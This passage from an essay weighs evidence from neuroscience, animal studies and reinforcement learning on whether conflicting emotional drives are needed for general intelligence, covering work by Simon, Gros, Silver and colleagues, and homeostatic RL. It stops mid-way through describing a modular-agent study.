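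Both groups had learned the pictures equally well by the end of training. Both approached nearly all the good pairs and avoided nearly all the bad ones. They differed only on the mixed pairs, which the patients approached 19 percentage points more often.

To find out why, the researchers fitted a model in which evidence accumulates over time until it reaches a threshold for either approaching or avoiding. When they saw a mixed pair, healthy people quickly built up evidence for avoiding, while the patients built up hardly any in either direction. The patients also started closer to the threshold for approaching and needed less evidence before they chose.

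The word *arbitrates* in the title of the 2014 paper may be too strong. *Disentangling Hippocampal and Amygdala Contribution to Human Anxiety-Like Behavior* lists several accounts of what the hippocampus does in these tasks. It may inhibit behaviour once there is a conflict, represent the threat, or suppress the representation of the reward. If it only represents the threat, patients would be less cautious because one side of the conflict is weaker, not because they settle conflicts badly. Bach and colleagues themselves suggest that the damage may impair the monitoring of threat. But the patients in the later study avoided purely bad pairs as reliably as anyone else, which is hard to explain if they only registered threats less well.

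### How the basal ganglia select one action

Besides caution, orderly behaviour requires the brain to send one coherent set of commands to the muscles. Several systems in the brain often compete for the same muscles, and sometimes for the same limited capacity to think. In *The basal ganglia*, Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) proposed that a group of structures deep in the brain evolved as a central switch to resolve this competition. They argue that a central switch has significant advantages in such cases.

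The switch works by releasing actions, more like a brake than an accelerator. The output of the basal ganglia constantly inhibits the pathways that produce movement. To select an action, they lift the inhibition on its pathway and keep or increase the inhibition on the others. In the computer model of Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, the share of a command that gets through is

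share = 1 − y/c

Here y is the current inhibition of that action, and c is the inhibition when no action is competing for control. If y falls to a quarter of c, three quarters of the command gets through. If y equals or exceeds c, none of it does.

The model compares actions by their salience, a number that combines signals from outside, such as the sight of food, with internal ones, such as hunger. Salience puts all actions on a common scale, so the mechanism doesn't need any information about what they are for.

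Prescott and colleagues used this model to control a small wheeled robot with a gripper, in a walled arena designed to resemble a hungry rat's situation in a new place. Foil-covered cylinders stood for food, and lit corners stood for safety. The robot's "fear" started high and fell with time in the arena. Its "hunger" rose until it carried a cylinder to a corner and put it down. The robot had five possible actions: looking for a wall, following a wall, looking for a cylinder, picking one up and depositing it.

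A robot like this could easily dither. Suppose hunger gives looking for cylinders a salience of 0.51 and fear gives wall-following 0.50. A step into the open might reverse the order, and the robot would then step back and restore it. Prescott and colleagues prevented this by letting an action increase its own salience while the robot is performing it. If looking for cylinders gains 0.1, the salience of wall-following has to rise above 0.61 before the robot turns back. The same persistence would help an animal stuck half-way down Miller's alley.

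They then varied the level of simulated dopamine, a chemical that affects how easily the basal ganglia release actions. Too little made the robot slow down and eventually left it unable to start moving, although stronger hunger or clearer sensory signals partly helped. Too much let losing actions interfere with the winning one, and the robot sometimes switched actions more often. Either extreme could leave it stuck in an unproductive pattern. Some of these problems resemble the effects of disturbed dopamine in people and animals, including the slowed movement of Parkinson's disease. Behaviour can therefore break down even when an agent's drives work normally.

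The theory is about what an animal does in the next few moments, not how it chooses between long-term goals. Girard, Lienard and colleagues (2020) note in *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia* that researchers still disagree about which structures and pathways select actions. Their model, based on monkey anatomy, selected actions even though its pathways overlapped heavily.

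The robot shows a gap in the thesis. Its two drives, hunger and fear, could conflict, so it needed a way to settle those conflicts, and settling them well let it gather food without abandoning safety. But the researchers supplied all five of its actions and tuned by hand the weights that put hunger and fear on the same scale. Conflicts between the drives never produced a new action. The selection mechanism alone does not explain why a person has far more actions available or how a person can invent new ones.

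### Conflict without emotion

People also face conflicts that involve no reward or threat. In the Stroop task, they see a colour word such as "red" printed in blue and have to report the colour of the letters, but reading the word gets in the way. In 2001 the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, monitors the conflict between incompatible responses that are active at the same time. They suggested that when this conflict is high, other parts of the brain focus attention more tightly on the task.

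One simple measure of conflict is the strength of one response multiplied by the strength of the other. Strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 give a conflict of 0.09, while two strengths of 0.5 give 0.25. So conflict is greatest when both responses are active and equally strong. A mismatched word usually causes less trouble when the word before it was also mismatched. The theory's explanation is that the earlier conflict has already strengthened the person's attention to colour.

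This is probably the clearest case of conflict making behaviour more flexible, because people adjust how they work without anyone telling them to. But the conflict is between a habit of reading and an instruction from the experimenter. If this kind of conflict is enough to improve control, then emotions are one of several sources of useful conflict.

Conflict also impairs performance at the time. Le Duc and colleagues gave their participants a Stroop task, in which mismatched words made them about eight percentage points less accurate and 0.4 to 0.5 seconds slower. The people with hippocampal damage did no worse than the others on this task, but they had chosen differently when a gain was set against a loss. The brain may therefore settle the two types of conflict by partly different means.

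### How emotion narrows the choice

Schreiber and Hallquist (2026), in *Neural Bases of Affect-Based Impulsivity*, propose that negative emotions often remove options, whereas the thesis holds that emotions add them. They study affect-based impulsivity, the tendency to act rashly while in an emotional state, which is common in several psychiatric conditions and predicts problems with alcohol and gambling.

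In one example, Ada is trying to fix the television when a disagreement with her boyfriend about a dessert turns into an argument. She feels ashamed, and her goal changes from watching a programme to getting rid of the shame. She now considers different actions, such as drinking, trying a breathing exercise, or going back to talk. She goes for a walk, but it doesn't help. She passes a bar, gets drunk, and comes home to another argument.

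In Schreiber and Hallquist's account, emotion affects several parts of this decision. Ada acts at all because she believes she can change how she feels. Her shame limits the options she considers to ones that fit the emotion, and it changes how she evaluates them. She relies more on what has made her feel better in the past and less on working out what her boyfriend would probably do. If she does imagine going back to talk, she may stop at the point where they both raise their voices, before they make up. The sign outside the bar then makes her pursue a drink more vigorously.

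The proposed biology involves stress hormones and noradrenaline, a chemical messenger linked to arousal. Moderate amounts of noradrenaline and dopamine help the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, carry out complex reasoning, but very high amounts disrupt that reasoning. So a mild emotion could improve deliberation, while an intense one cuts it short. At the same time, stress hormones make the brain's reward system more responsive to cues such as the bar sign.

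Much of this is still a hypothesis. Schreiber and Hallquist built their account from earlier studies of stress, learning and impulsivity, and proposed experiments to test it. They consider only negative emotions. Earlier research links this kind of impulsivity to difficulty holding back responses, but gives mixed results on whether it involves riskier decisions.

Narrowing the actions a person considers can be useful, because nobody has time to consider everything she could do, and an emotion that brings a few relevant actions to mind may save her from endless deliberation. Different emotions also bring different actions to mind, so someone capable of shame, anger and affection may do a wider variety of things over a year than someone capable of only one of them. But within a single episode the options do narrow, which counts against any version of the thesis on which a strong emotion increases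 the options a person considers at the time.

### Whether conflict widens ability

Two of these lines of research give the breadth claim some support. In the token game, people who both wanted the tokens and feared the predator adjusted their caution to the danger and to the amount they stood to lose. Bach (2016), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Anxiety-Like Behavioral Inhibition*, found that people in a similar game held back more or less depending on what had happened to them before. This suggests that people can learn when to hold back, rather than doing so as a fixed reflex.

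But flexible behaviour in one task is not the same as being able to do many tasks, and the flexibility may not have required an emotional conflict. Bach and colleagues point out that standard economic theory might predict most of the adjustments they saw. A program that weighed each possible gain and loss by its probability could also become more careful as the danger and the stakes rose. Where people departed from this, they were not obviously better off. As the rounds went on, they often treated the medium threat almost like the high one.

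The patients studied by Le Duc and colleagues are more of a problem for the thesis, because they settle conflicts between reward and loss in an unusual way and still reason as well as other people. On a test of reasoning with visual patterns, seven of them averaged 18.1 out of 30, while the healthy group averaged 17.4. The patients' scores on verbal reasoning and vocabulary were also normal or better. If settling such conflicts well were important for reasoning in general, one would expect the patients to score lower.

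The result has limits. The patients still had conflicts, and mixed pairs slowed both groups by about 0.7 seconds. The patients also had years to develop their abilities before the damage. Emotional conflict might help people acquire a wide range of skills, and a test of adult reasoning would not reveal that. Pattern puzzles also do not require anyone to choose between a reward and a danger.

Miller's rats with the wheel raise another difficulty, because they learned something new without any rival drive. Turning a wheel to open a door is not an inborn reaction to fear, so the rats had to learn it. Fear alone drove the learning, since they had no food to give up and nothing to gain by staying in the white half of the box. The woman who shouted at her friend likewise learned from guilt alone.

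Conflict might still plausibly help. Anger may make the woman think of confrontations, and affection may make her think of ways to make peace. If she feels both, she has more ideas to work with, and a quiet conversation over lunch draws on both kinds. Frijda and colleagues made a similar argument, that one concern can make it acceptable to act against another. But she also needs to see that a single action could serve both aims, and seeing this may be ordinary reasoning about people.

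None of these experiments tested this possibility. To test it directly, researchers would put some people in a mixed emotional state, others in a state dominated by one emotion, and others in a neutral state, then count the workable solutions each group found to a quarrel like the woman's. They would also have to give each group unfamiliar problems unrelated to the quarrel. If mixed emotions helped only with the quarrel, conflict would be useful for dealing with the situations that cause it, but would explain little about how people learn subjects such as algebra.

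## How emotions decide which goal to pursue

Learning algebra takes time that a person could spend on friends, food or sleep. She therefore faces a time-allocation problem: she has to settle which goals to pursue, in what order and for how long, when she has little time and knows little about the future. Emotions might widen her abilities by solving this problem, even if they never suggest a new way to handle a quarrel. If emotions solve it and nothing else can, they matter even for abilities that seem to have nothing to do with emotion.

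### Simon's interrupts

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, answered the psychologist Ulric Neisser. Neisser had complained that computer programs had no emotions and pursued a single goal, while human thinking is bound up with feelings and nearly always serves several motives at once. Simon agreed that this was true of the programs of the day and tried to work out what they lacked by asking what a machine with many goals would need.

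Simon assumed that the brain does roughly one thing at a time. In a tenth of a second, it can work on only a few familiar items, and memorising a pair of nonsense syllables can take half a minute. The brain runs many processes in parallel, but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that attention and deliberate action are limited.

A mind that pursues one goal at a time must have ways of stopping, or it would never move on from its first goal. Simon listed four. Someone writing a report for work might stop because she has finished it, because it is good enough to send (which Simon called "satisficing"), because she has run out of time, or because everything she tried has failed.

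The mind also needs a way to serve several goals. It can put them in a queue, or give each one a regular slot, as people do with sleep. It can also combine several goals in one task. For example, someone who wants dinner usually also wants it to be cooked and legally obtained. A queue works well as long as the goals take up only a small part of the available time and each one joins the queue early enough. Simon concluded from this that a system that does one thing at a time can serve many needs without a special mechanism for emotion, which poses a difficulty for the thesis that general intelligence depends on emotions.

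Simon used emotion to explain how people respond to goals that cannot wait. If a woman writing a report smells smoke, taking her goals in order from a queue would have her finish the report before leaving the building. She therefore needs a process that checks for trouble almost continuously while she works and can interrupt her. Simon identified much of what people call emotion with this interruption. The trigger may be an outside event such as a loud noise, a bodily need that is becoming urgent, or a memory, as when she suddenly thinks of a friend who repeated her secret and loses her place.

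Simon proposed that each bodily drive grows with the time since the animal last satisfied it, and interrupts what the animal is doing when it reaches a threshold. Suppose thirst rises by 10 points an hour, hunger rises by 4, and both interrupt at 60. Thirst interrupts after 6 hours and hunger after 15, which suits an animal that can store more food than water.

Interrupts also affect what an animal learns. Simon thought that motivation influences learning mainly by directing attention. A hungry rat that gets a shock in a maze learns where the shock occurs, even though this has nothing to do with finding food. He predicted that a hungrier rat would be harder to interrupt and would learn less about things unrelated to food. An agent whose goals displace one another might therefore learn a wider range of things than one that never leaves its current task. But Simon also expected animals to learn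 most about things of no immediate use when they had no pressing needs. By that reasoning, a calm animal with time to look around would learn the widest range.

He expected interruptions to become rarer with practice. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to watch the road, while an experienced cyclist can ride and talk at the same time. A salesman finds customers less stressful once he can predict what they will say. Emotion should therefore matter most in unfamiliar situations, which are also the ones that test how general intelligence is. It can also do harm in those situations, because repeated interruptions may disrupt the response that the first one prompted.

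Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) group Simon with theorists who think that emotions arise when several goals interrupt or clash with one another. According to the thesis, however, emotions produce the conflict. The difference matters for the necessity claim because an agent could have conflicting goals, and switch between them efficiently, without first having emotions. Computers, for example, routinely suspend one job to deal with a more urgent one. Simon gives a good reason to think that any agent with urgent needs must have a way to interrupt what it is doing. This supports the weak version of the claim, which requires only a functional equivalent of emotions. Aaron Sloman, the philosopher who denies that intelligence requires emotions, later developed Simon's idea.

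Interrupts also leave much of the time-allocation problem unsolved. An interrupt can make the woman leave a burning building, but it doesn't help her decide whether to spend a free Saturday on the violin, her friends or learning algebra.

### Gros's argument from limited foresight

Claudius Gros's *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems* (2009) distinguishes two layers of drives in animals. Survival drives keep things like blood sugar and blood pressure within safe limits. Once the animal is safe, emotional drives such as curiosity and sociability take over. People also have a third layer, acquired from their culture, which may include a love of the violin. An animal with only survival drives would spend all its time improving its chances of staying alive, which is a poor use of time when nothing threatens it and it could be exploring.

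In Gros's account, the brain does this with neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how readily whole regions of the brain respond. They can put an animal into a focused mode, in which it sticks to its task, or a curious one, in which it is easily distracted and learns about its surroundings. The same animal may therefore behave differently in the same place on different days.

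Gros has two arguments that only emotion could choose an agent's goals. The first is that reasoning can tell us how to reach a goal but not which goals to have, an idea philosophers usually associate with David Hume. If this is right, it applies even to a being with unlimited computing power. But it shows only that an agent needs values that it did not arrive at by reasoning. A list of priorities from a programmer would meet that requirement, and few people would call such a list an emotion.

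The other argument is about whether an agent could rank its goals by working out how much reward each would bring over its whole life. Gros doubted in 2011 that anyone could write down such a long-term measure of success for an agent that might face any situation, let alone calculate it in time. He develops the point in *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences*. Most complex systems are chaotic, so small errors in a forecast grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, forecasting one more day with the same accuracy takes starting information twice as precise, and forecasting ten more days takes information about a thousand times as precise. A faster computer would therefore help very little. Other people make forecasting harder still, because they are also trying to predict what the agent will do, and if everyone improves at this, nobody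 gains much.

Gros concludes that no agent, living or artificial, can rank its goals by calculation. In his view, people use reasoning to work out what each option might lead to and emotions to weight the results.

Gros's premise seems right, but his conclusion does not follow from it. If no agent can calculate the best possible life, emotional agents have to approximate it too. Emotion is one way to approximate, and satisficing is another. AlphaGo cannot calculate a game of Go to the end, yet it plays extremely well by estimating its chance of winning. Gros accepts that maximising a single measure works for limited tasks like chess, but doubts that it works for agents that have to cope with anything.

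His best example for this doubt is a parent who plays chess with a small child and may want to lose without the child noticing. A program rewarded for winning has the wrong goal here, and the rules of chess would not reveal this. The parent's goal comes from affection for the child. A programmer could add a rule for games with children, but there are too many such cases to list in advance.

The argument is most persuasive about options that nobody foresaw. Gros calls emotions "abstract" criteria because they apply to almost any activity. A person can be frustrated by playing the violin badly or by getting a speeding ticket. She can therefore judge a new activity without being told what it is worth. Any agent with general intelligence needs some ability of this kind. Whether a single reward signal could provide it is a separate question.

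Gros also claims that an agent with more options needs more emotions. An animal that only sleeps and looks for food does not need dozens of moods, whereas people attach different mixtures of anger, envy, trust and satisfaction to different kinds of choice. He speculates that machines more intelligent than us would also be more emotional. But if frustration can apply to both violins and speeding tickets, a few emotions might be enough for a very large number of activities. We can examine this more closely with a model that Gros built to illustrate his theory.

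### A model that matches experience to character

The TAES model ("time allocation via emotional stationarity") describes a game-playing program that chooses which game to play next. After each game, the program classifies it as satisfying, challenging or boring. Winning is satisfying, especially in a complex game. A game is challenging if the program came close to losing or often had many promising moves. It is boring if the program's estimated chance of winning stayed high throughout, say above 70%. These tests don't depend on the rules of any particular game, so they work equally well for chess, Go and many other games.

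The program has a "character", which is the proportion of each kind of experience it aims for:

C = (P_S, P_C, P_B)

The letters stand for satisfaction, challenge and boredom, and the three proportions add up to 1. For each activity α, the program also keeps a record E^α of how often that activity has been satisfying, challenging or boring. If it spends a share q_α of its time on each activity, its overall experience is

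E = Σ q_α E^α

The table shows an invented case with two games.

| | Satisfying | Challenging | Boring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Go | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Half chess, half Go | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Character | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The program chooses its shares so that its experience is as close as possible to its character. It measures the gap with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of proportions differ:

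D = Σ P_i log(P_i / E_i)

Here i runs over the three kinds of experience, and D is zero when experience and character match exactly. With natural logarithms, D is about 0.11 if the program plays only chess and about 0.09 if it plays only Go. The program plays each game half the time because that makes D zero. A program designed to get as many satisfying games as possible would play only chess.

Luck can upset the balance for a while. Suppose the program has met several weak opponents, and of its last ten games, five were boring, three satisfying and two challenging. Gros defines an emotional drive as the difference between the proportion the program wants and the proportion it has recently had:

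M_i = P_i − p_i(N_a)

N_a is the number of recent activities counted, here ten. For boredom, M_B = 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the program has had too much of it. The drive is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for challenge and 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 for satisfaction. These drives conflict because the shortage of satisfaction favours chess, while the shortage of challenge and the excess of boredom favour Go. Gros suggests acting on a drive once it becomes excessive. Boredom is furthest from its target, so the program plays Go.

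Competing drives create variety in this model but, as with the foraging robot, only among things the program can already do. Any effect on ability would have to come through practice. A program that improves by playing will become good at both games, rather than just one, if it divides its time between them.

The variety also depends on the character, and so on whoever or whatever sets it. If a program with the same two games has a target of 20% satisfaction, 70% challenge and 10% boredom, its best choice is to play only Go, which gives a D of about 0.03. Even one game of chess in ten raises D to about 0.04. The program would take up something new only if it also had a tendency to explore, which Gros mentions as a possible addition to the model. Emotional drives can therefore narrow an agent's range of activities as well as broaden it.

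Suppose the first program gains access to a chat room and finds chatting satisfying, challenging and boring in exactly the proportions it wants. It could chat all day, divide its time between chess and Go, or do any mixture of these, and D would always be zero. Its three emotions therefore give it no reason to prefer one of these options, but a fourth, such as loneliness, could. This only partly supports Gros's claim that more options call for more emotions, because the program doesn't need a new emotion for each new activity and could also break the tie by tossing a coin or following a timetable.

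Gros considers adding ordinary rewards, such as credits for winning. The program could give more weight to credits from activities that suit its character, or it could treat the desire for credits as one more emotion with its own target. In the second case the program still minimises a single number, D, so TAES is a particular choice of what to optimise rather than an alternative to optimising.

*Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria* presents TAES as an illustration and reports no experiment with people or machines. Gros does not claim that the model corresponds to processes in the brain. In an earlier version of the idea, the brain rewards itself when an emotion returns to its preferred level, as when an angry person calms down and feels content. Gros said in 2009 that there was no direct clinical evidence for this in general.

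He writes that detailed tests of TAES are "yet to be developed", but he sketches one. Researchers would assess people's characters, let them choose freely among several similar tasks of varying difficulty, and check whether their mix of tasks matched their characters. A match would be weak evidence, since almost any theory predicts that people who like challenges will choose challenging tasks. A more distinctive prediction is that after a long run of challenges, someone who loves them will choose something dull to restore the balance. Researchers would have to rule out tiredness as the reason for that choice.

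### Emotional range and intelligence across species

Gros also appeals to evolution, observing that animals with greater cognitive abilities seem to have more emotional states and that humans are both the most intelligent and most emotional species. He asks whether this is "a caprice of nature" or a sign that higher intelligence needs a rich emotional life.

The pattern is hard to confirm because researchers disagree about what an emotion is, so they cannot easily count how many a species has. Gros cites studies that found something like anxiety in flies, something like optimism in bumblebees, and emotion-like states in fish that depend on how the fish appraise their surroundings. If these interpretations are right, basic emotions are far more widespread than anything like human intelligence, and Gros's pattern must concern finer emotions such as pride. Gros, like most people, finds it hard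 to imagine a fly taking pride in what it does. But pride requires some idea of oneself and of how one appears to others, so intelligence may have come first and made pride possible.

A third factor might also have increased both emotion and intelligence. Gros discusses the anterior insula, a part of the cortex that receives signals from inside the body and is fully developed only in the higher apes. It seems to contribute both to feelings and to flexible judgements of value. If it grew for some other reason, emotion and intelligence could have expanded together without either needing the other.

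The best-known experiment on emotion and intelligence in animals found that less fearful animals performed better. The anthropologist Brian Hare and his colleagues tested young foxes from a population that breeders had selected for 45 years for approaching people without fear or aggression. These foxes were as good as dog puppies at using human gestures, and better than foxes not bred this way. Breeders had not selected either group of foxes for this skill. Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* sets out one explanation, that the skill was a by-product of losing the fear and lack of interest that had kept the foxes from applying their existing social skills to people. Hare told Air & Space Magazine that the breeders had not selected the foxes to be smarter, and that the process "starts with emotional restraint".

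This is good evidence that a change in an animal's emotions can change what it is able to do. It doesn't support the idea that more emotion means more intelligence. Nor does it refute Gros, because the tame foxes may have had just as many emotions as the others, in a different balance. A fox that is less afraid of people is less reluctant to approach them, so the conflict between approaching and avoiding them may have weakened. Following a gesture is also only one skill, not a measure of general intelligence.

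As intelligence grew, control over emotions may have increased while the number of emotions did not. Gros considers the ability to restrain an impulse, such as the desire for unhealthy food, a defining human trait. He suggests that feelings evolved to make this control possible, since people could not deliberately control preferences they could not notice.

In the largest study of self-control across species, *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), MacLean, Hare and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In one, an animal found food in the same container three times, then watched the experimenter move the food to another container. To succeed, it had to resist searching in the old place. In the other, the animal learned to get food out of an opaque tube by reaching in at the end. It then had to do the same with a transparent tube, without bumping into the side as it reached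 for food it could see.

Species with larger brains generally did better, and absolute brain size predicted scores much better than brain size relative to the body. Among primates, species that ate more kinds of food also did better, and brain size and breadth of diet together accounted for 80% of the differences between species. Social group size did not predict scores. The Asian elephant was an exception to the general pattern, with the largest brain in the study and the lowest score on the task with the containers.

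The connection with diet is interesting because an animal that can abandon a habit may be better at finding new foods, which would make it more general in a modest sense. But the study did not measure emotions. A monkey that bumps into a transparent tube is moving clumsily and need not be feeling a strong emotion. Even if both tasks measure impulse control, they don't measure how many different impulses a species has.

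It is also unclear whether the two tasks measure the same thing. MacLean and colleagues found that species which did well on one tended to do well on the other. In *Self-control has a social role in primates*, Dunbar and Shultz (2025) reanalysed these results along with data from other studies. In one set of five tasks, all supposedly about holding back a response, the scores of seven primate species fell into two groups. Scores on the container task varied with the size of a species' social group and the distance it travels in a day. Dunbar and Shultz think the tube task has more to do with understanding how objects work.

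The proposed explanation for the social link is a conflict between drives. A monkey that goes on eating when the rest of its group moves off may lose its companions. To keep the group together, each animal must sometimes stop eating while it is still hungry, or keep moving when it would like to rest. If this pressure shaped the brains of monkeys and apes, then primate intelligence depends historically on conflicts between hunger and the need for company. That could support the thesis, but these results cannot establish it, because the analysis relates scores to group size and travel and includes no observations of animals settling such conflicts.

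Dunbar and Shultz go further and argue that only monkeys and apes have this kind of self-control, because only they did better than chance on the container task. But the comparison included just three species of bird and one of rodent, far too few to show that other animals lack the ability. Dunbar and Shultz also did not correct for how closely the species are related, saying that earlier analyses had found no effect of relatedness. But MacLean and colleagues had reported that closely related species tended to have similar scores.

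Birds complicate the connection with brain size. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds do about as well as great apes on a motor self-regulation task, with much smaller brains. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, points out that brain size still predicts scores across bird species. Diet isn't a consistent guide either. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* describes a study in which pheasants that did badly on such tasks ate a wider range of foods.

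Evidence about differences between people bears more directly on Gros's claim because it concerns emotional range. He cites Igor Grossmann, Harrison Oakes and Henri Santos (2019), who linked greater "emodiversity", the variety of emotions a person experiences, to wiser reasoning, regardless of how intense the emotions were. Gros takes this as a sign that complex decisions call for more emotions. But the reasoning may instead explain the emotional variety. Someone who thinks carefully about a setback may notice that she is disappointed, relieved and a little ashamed, where another person just feels bad.

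Crows could provide a better test of Gros's claim, because they and the apes evolved their intelligence largely independently. If every clever lineage had also developed a wide range of emotions on its own, the link between the two would be less likely to be a coincidence. A clever species with few emotions would count against the claim. Researchers would need to measure emotional range without simply counting the human emotions they recognised in an animal.

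Even a perfect correlation between emotion and intelligence across animals would not show that intelligence needs emotion. Gros notes that the neuromodulators involved in emotion occur throughout the animal kingdom and probably came before higher forms of thinking. Every intelligent animal has therefore inherited some affective system from less intelligent ancestors, whether or not its intelligence depends on that system.

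## Several drives compared with a single reward

Evolution has kept intelligence and competing drives together, but engineers can separate them. They can give one learning program several drives and another a single reward, then compare what the two learn to do. If the program with a single reward can learn everything the other can, competing drives are at most one convenient route to intelligence.

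### The case for one reward

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. For example, to earn much reward, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to recognise dirty plates, remember where the pans go, avoid people and understand someone who tells it that a cup is still in use. Nobody would need to reward these abilities separately. Wang's slides reviewing the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, list perception, language, social intelligence and generalisation among the abilities that the hypothesis covers. The paper's most ambitious suggestion is that powerful agents that learn to maximise reward could amount to artificial general intelligence.

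The rival, single-reward explanation is that a wide range of abilities comes from the demands of a complicated world, not from conflicting impulses. Emotions could still have a role. An animal might develop fear because it helps the animal collect reward, but another learner could then collect the same reward without fear.

The hypothesis is hard to refute because, if a learner with one reward fails to become very capable, a defender can say that its world was too simple or its training too short. It is more useful to ask whether a learner with several drives gets further than a learner with one reward, given the same experience and computing power.

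In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) object to the assumption that reward must be a single number. They point out that Silver and colleagues think one number can represent a weighted combination of several objectives, and regard methods that keep objectives apart as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues dispute that using a single number is the more general approach.

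If the kitchen robot gets 1 point for each clean plate and loses 5 for each broken one, a total of 5 could mean five clean plates, or ten clean plates and one breakage. If the owner later decides that breakages matter twice as much, a robot that kept separate records can reweight them, while one that recorded only totals has to learn again. Hunger and thirst also change in importance from hour to hour, so an animal might benefit from keeping separate records too. A learner with two separate goals can also look for options where it couldn't do better on either goal without doing worse on the other. *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences* mentions this as one way to handle a program whose goals are to earn credits and to have experiences that suit its character.

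### Goals that do not fit into one number

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, one of Silver's co-authors, had earlier proposed the narrower "reward hypothesis", which says that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out when this is true. The hypothesis holds for an agent whose preferences obey the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, together with one further axiom about how outcomes now trade off against later ones. Roughly, the standard axioms require that the agent can compare any two options, that its preferences do not run in a circle, that mixing the same third possibility into both options does not reverse its choice, and that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.

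*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies two kinds of goals that these conditions exclude. A single reward cannot express incomparable goals, such as a friendship and a career that someone can neither rank nor call equal. It also cannot express incommensurable goals, where no amount of one makes up for the loss of another. The prisoner who endures torture to protect a comrade may have goals of the second kind. Suppose we represent him with a reward of −10 for the pain and −1,000 for betraying his comrade. He will accept the pain to prevent a certain betrayal. But if his silence would lower the chance of betrayal by only half a percentage point, it saves him just 5 points, so he should talk to avoid the pain. With a larger penalty for betrayal, he would stay silent for smaller reductions in that chance, but he would still talk if the reduction were small enough.

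*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that, for some tasks, no reward that depends only on the present situation can capture what the designer wants. For example, a designer may want a robot to lay every fork on the left or every fork on the right, but not to mix the two. If the reward depends only on the place setting in front of the robot, and left and right are equally good at each one, a mixed table earns as much as a consistent one. The designer can often fix this by letting the robot remember where it put the first fork, so the example supports adding memory rather than a second drive.

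These results limit what a single reward can express, but we can infer little from them about how many things a learner can do. A prisoner who would give in for a large enough reward may be less admirable than one who would refuse any reward, but he could still learn algebra, navigation and chess. The limits matter more if judging which goals are worth pursuing is part of intelligence. Even then, having several drives would not be enough to avoid them, because an agent that adds its drives together to reach a decision puts them on a common scale, as a single reward does.

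### Reward from bodily needs

In standard reinforcement learning, the designer chooses the reward. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) examines where the reward comes from in a living being. Its answer builds on *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014), which defines primary rewards as outcomes that fulfil bodily needs. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar close to certain levels, called set points. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward is the reduction in the animal's overall distance from its set points.

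In the simplest version, the distance for food and water is

d = √[(f* − f)² + (w* − w)²]

Here f and w are the current levels of food and water in the body, and f* and w* are the set points. The reward for eating or drinking is the distance from the set points before minus the distance after. Let both set points be 10.

| Food and water before | Intake | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
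|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 3 food | 5 | 3.16 | 1.84 |
| 6 and 7 | 3 water | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 and 10 | 3 food | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 and 10 | 3 food | 0 | 3 | −3 |

In the first two rows, the animal is hungrier than it is thirsty, and food is worth more to it than water. In the third row, the same animal is not thirsty, and the same meal is worth 3 instead of 1.84, so thirst reduces the value of food. Yoshida and colleagues report that researchers have observed such competition between needs in behaviour. In the last row, the animal is full, so the meal moves it away from its set point and counts as a punishment. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the same theory to salt to try to explain why the brain's dopamine response depends on need as well as taste.

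Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as stable as it can. The proof requires that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. For example, if the animal at 6 and 7 takes four units of food and then three of water, it earns 2 and then 3. If it drinks first, it earns 1 and then 4. If later rewards counted in full, both orders would be worth 5. But if a reward one step later counts for 90% of its value, eating first is worth 2 + 2.7 = 4.7 and drinking first is worth 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. The animal therefore deals with the greater need first, without a separate mechanism for ranking its goals.

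A learner of this kind can also act before a need arises. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, a bell regularly rang before cold spells, and the simulated animal learned to shiver at the bell, so its temperature was already rising when the cold arrived. Yoshida and colleagues add that the best long-run policy may make one need worse for a time. A fever, for example, raises body temperature but helps to end an infection.

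In homeostatic learning, an animal has several conflicting drives but learns from a single reward. To test whether keeping the drives separate has any advantage, researchers have to compare this animal with one that has a separate learner for each drive.

### Four needs in a small world

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared several drives with a single reward. The simulated agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different corner of a square. It could observe only the nine cells around it and its own four internal levels. Every level started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 at each step. An agent that stayed with one resource would meet one need while the other three grew. The agent began in the centre, where it could see almost none of any resource,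 and had 30,000 steps to learn without being reset.

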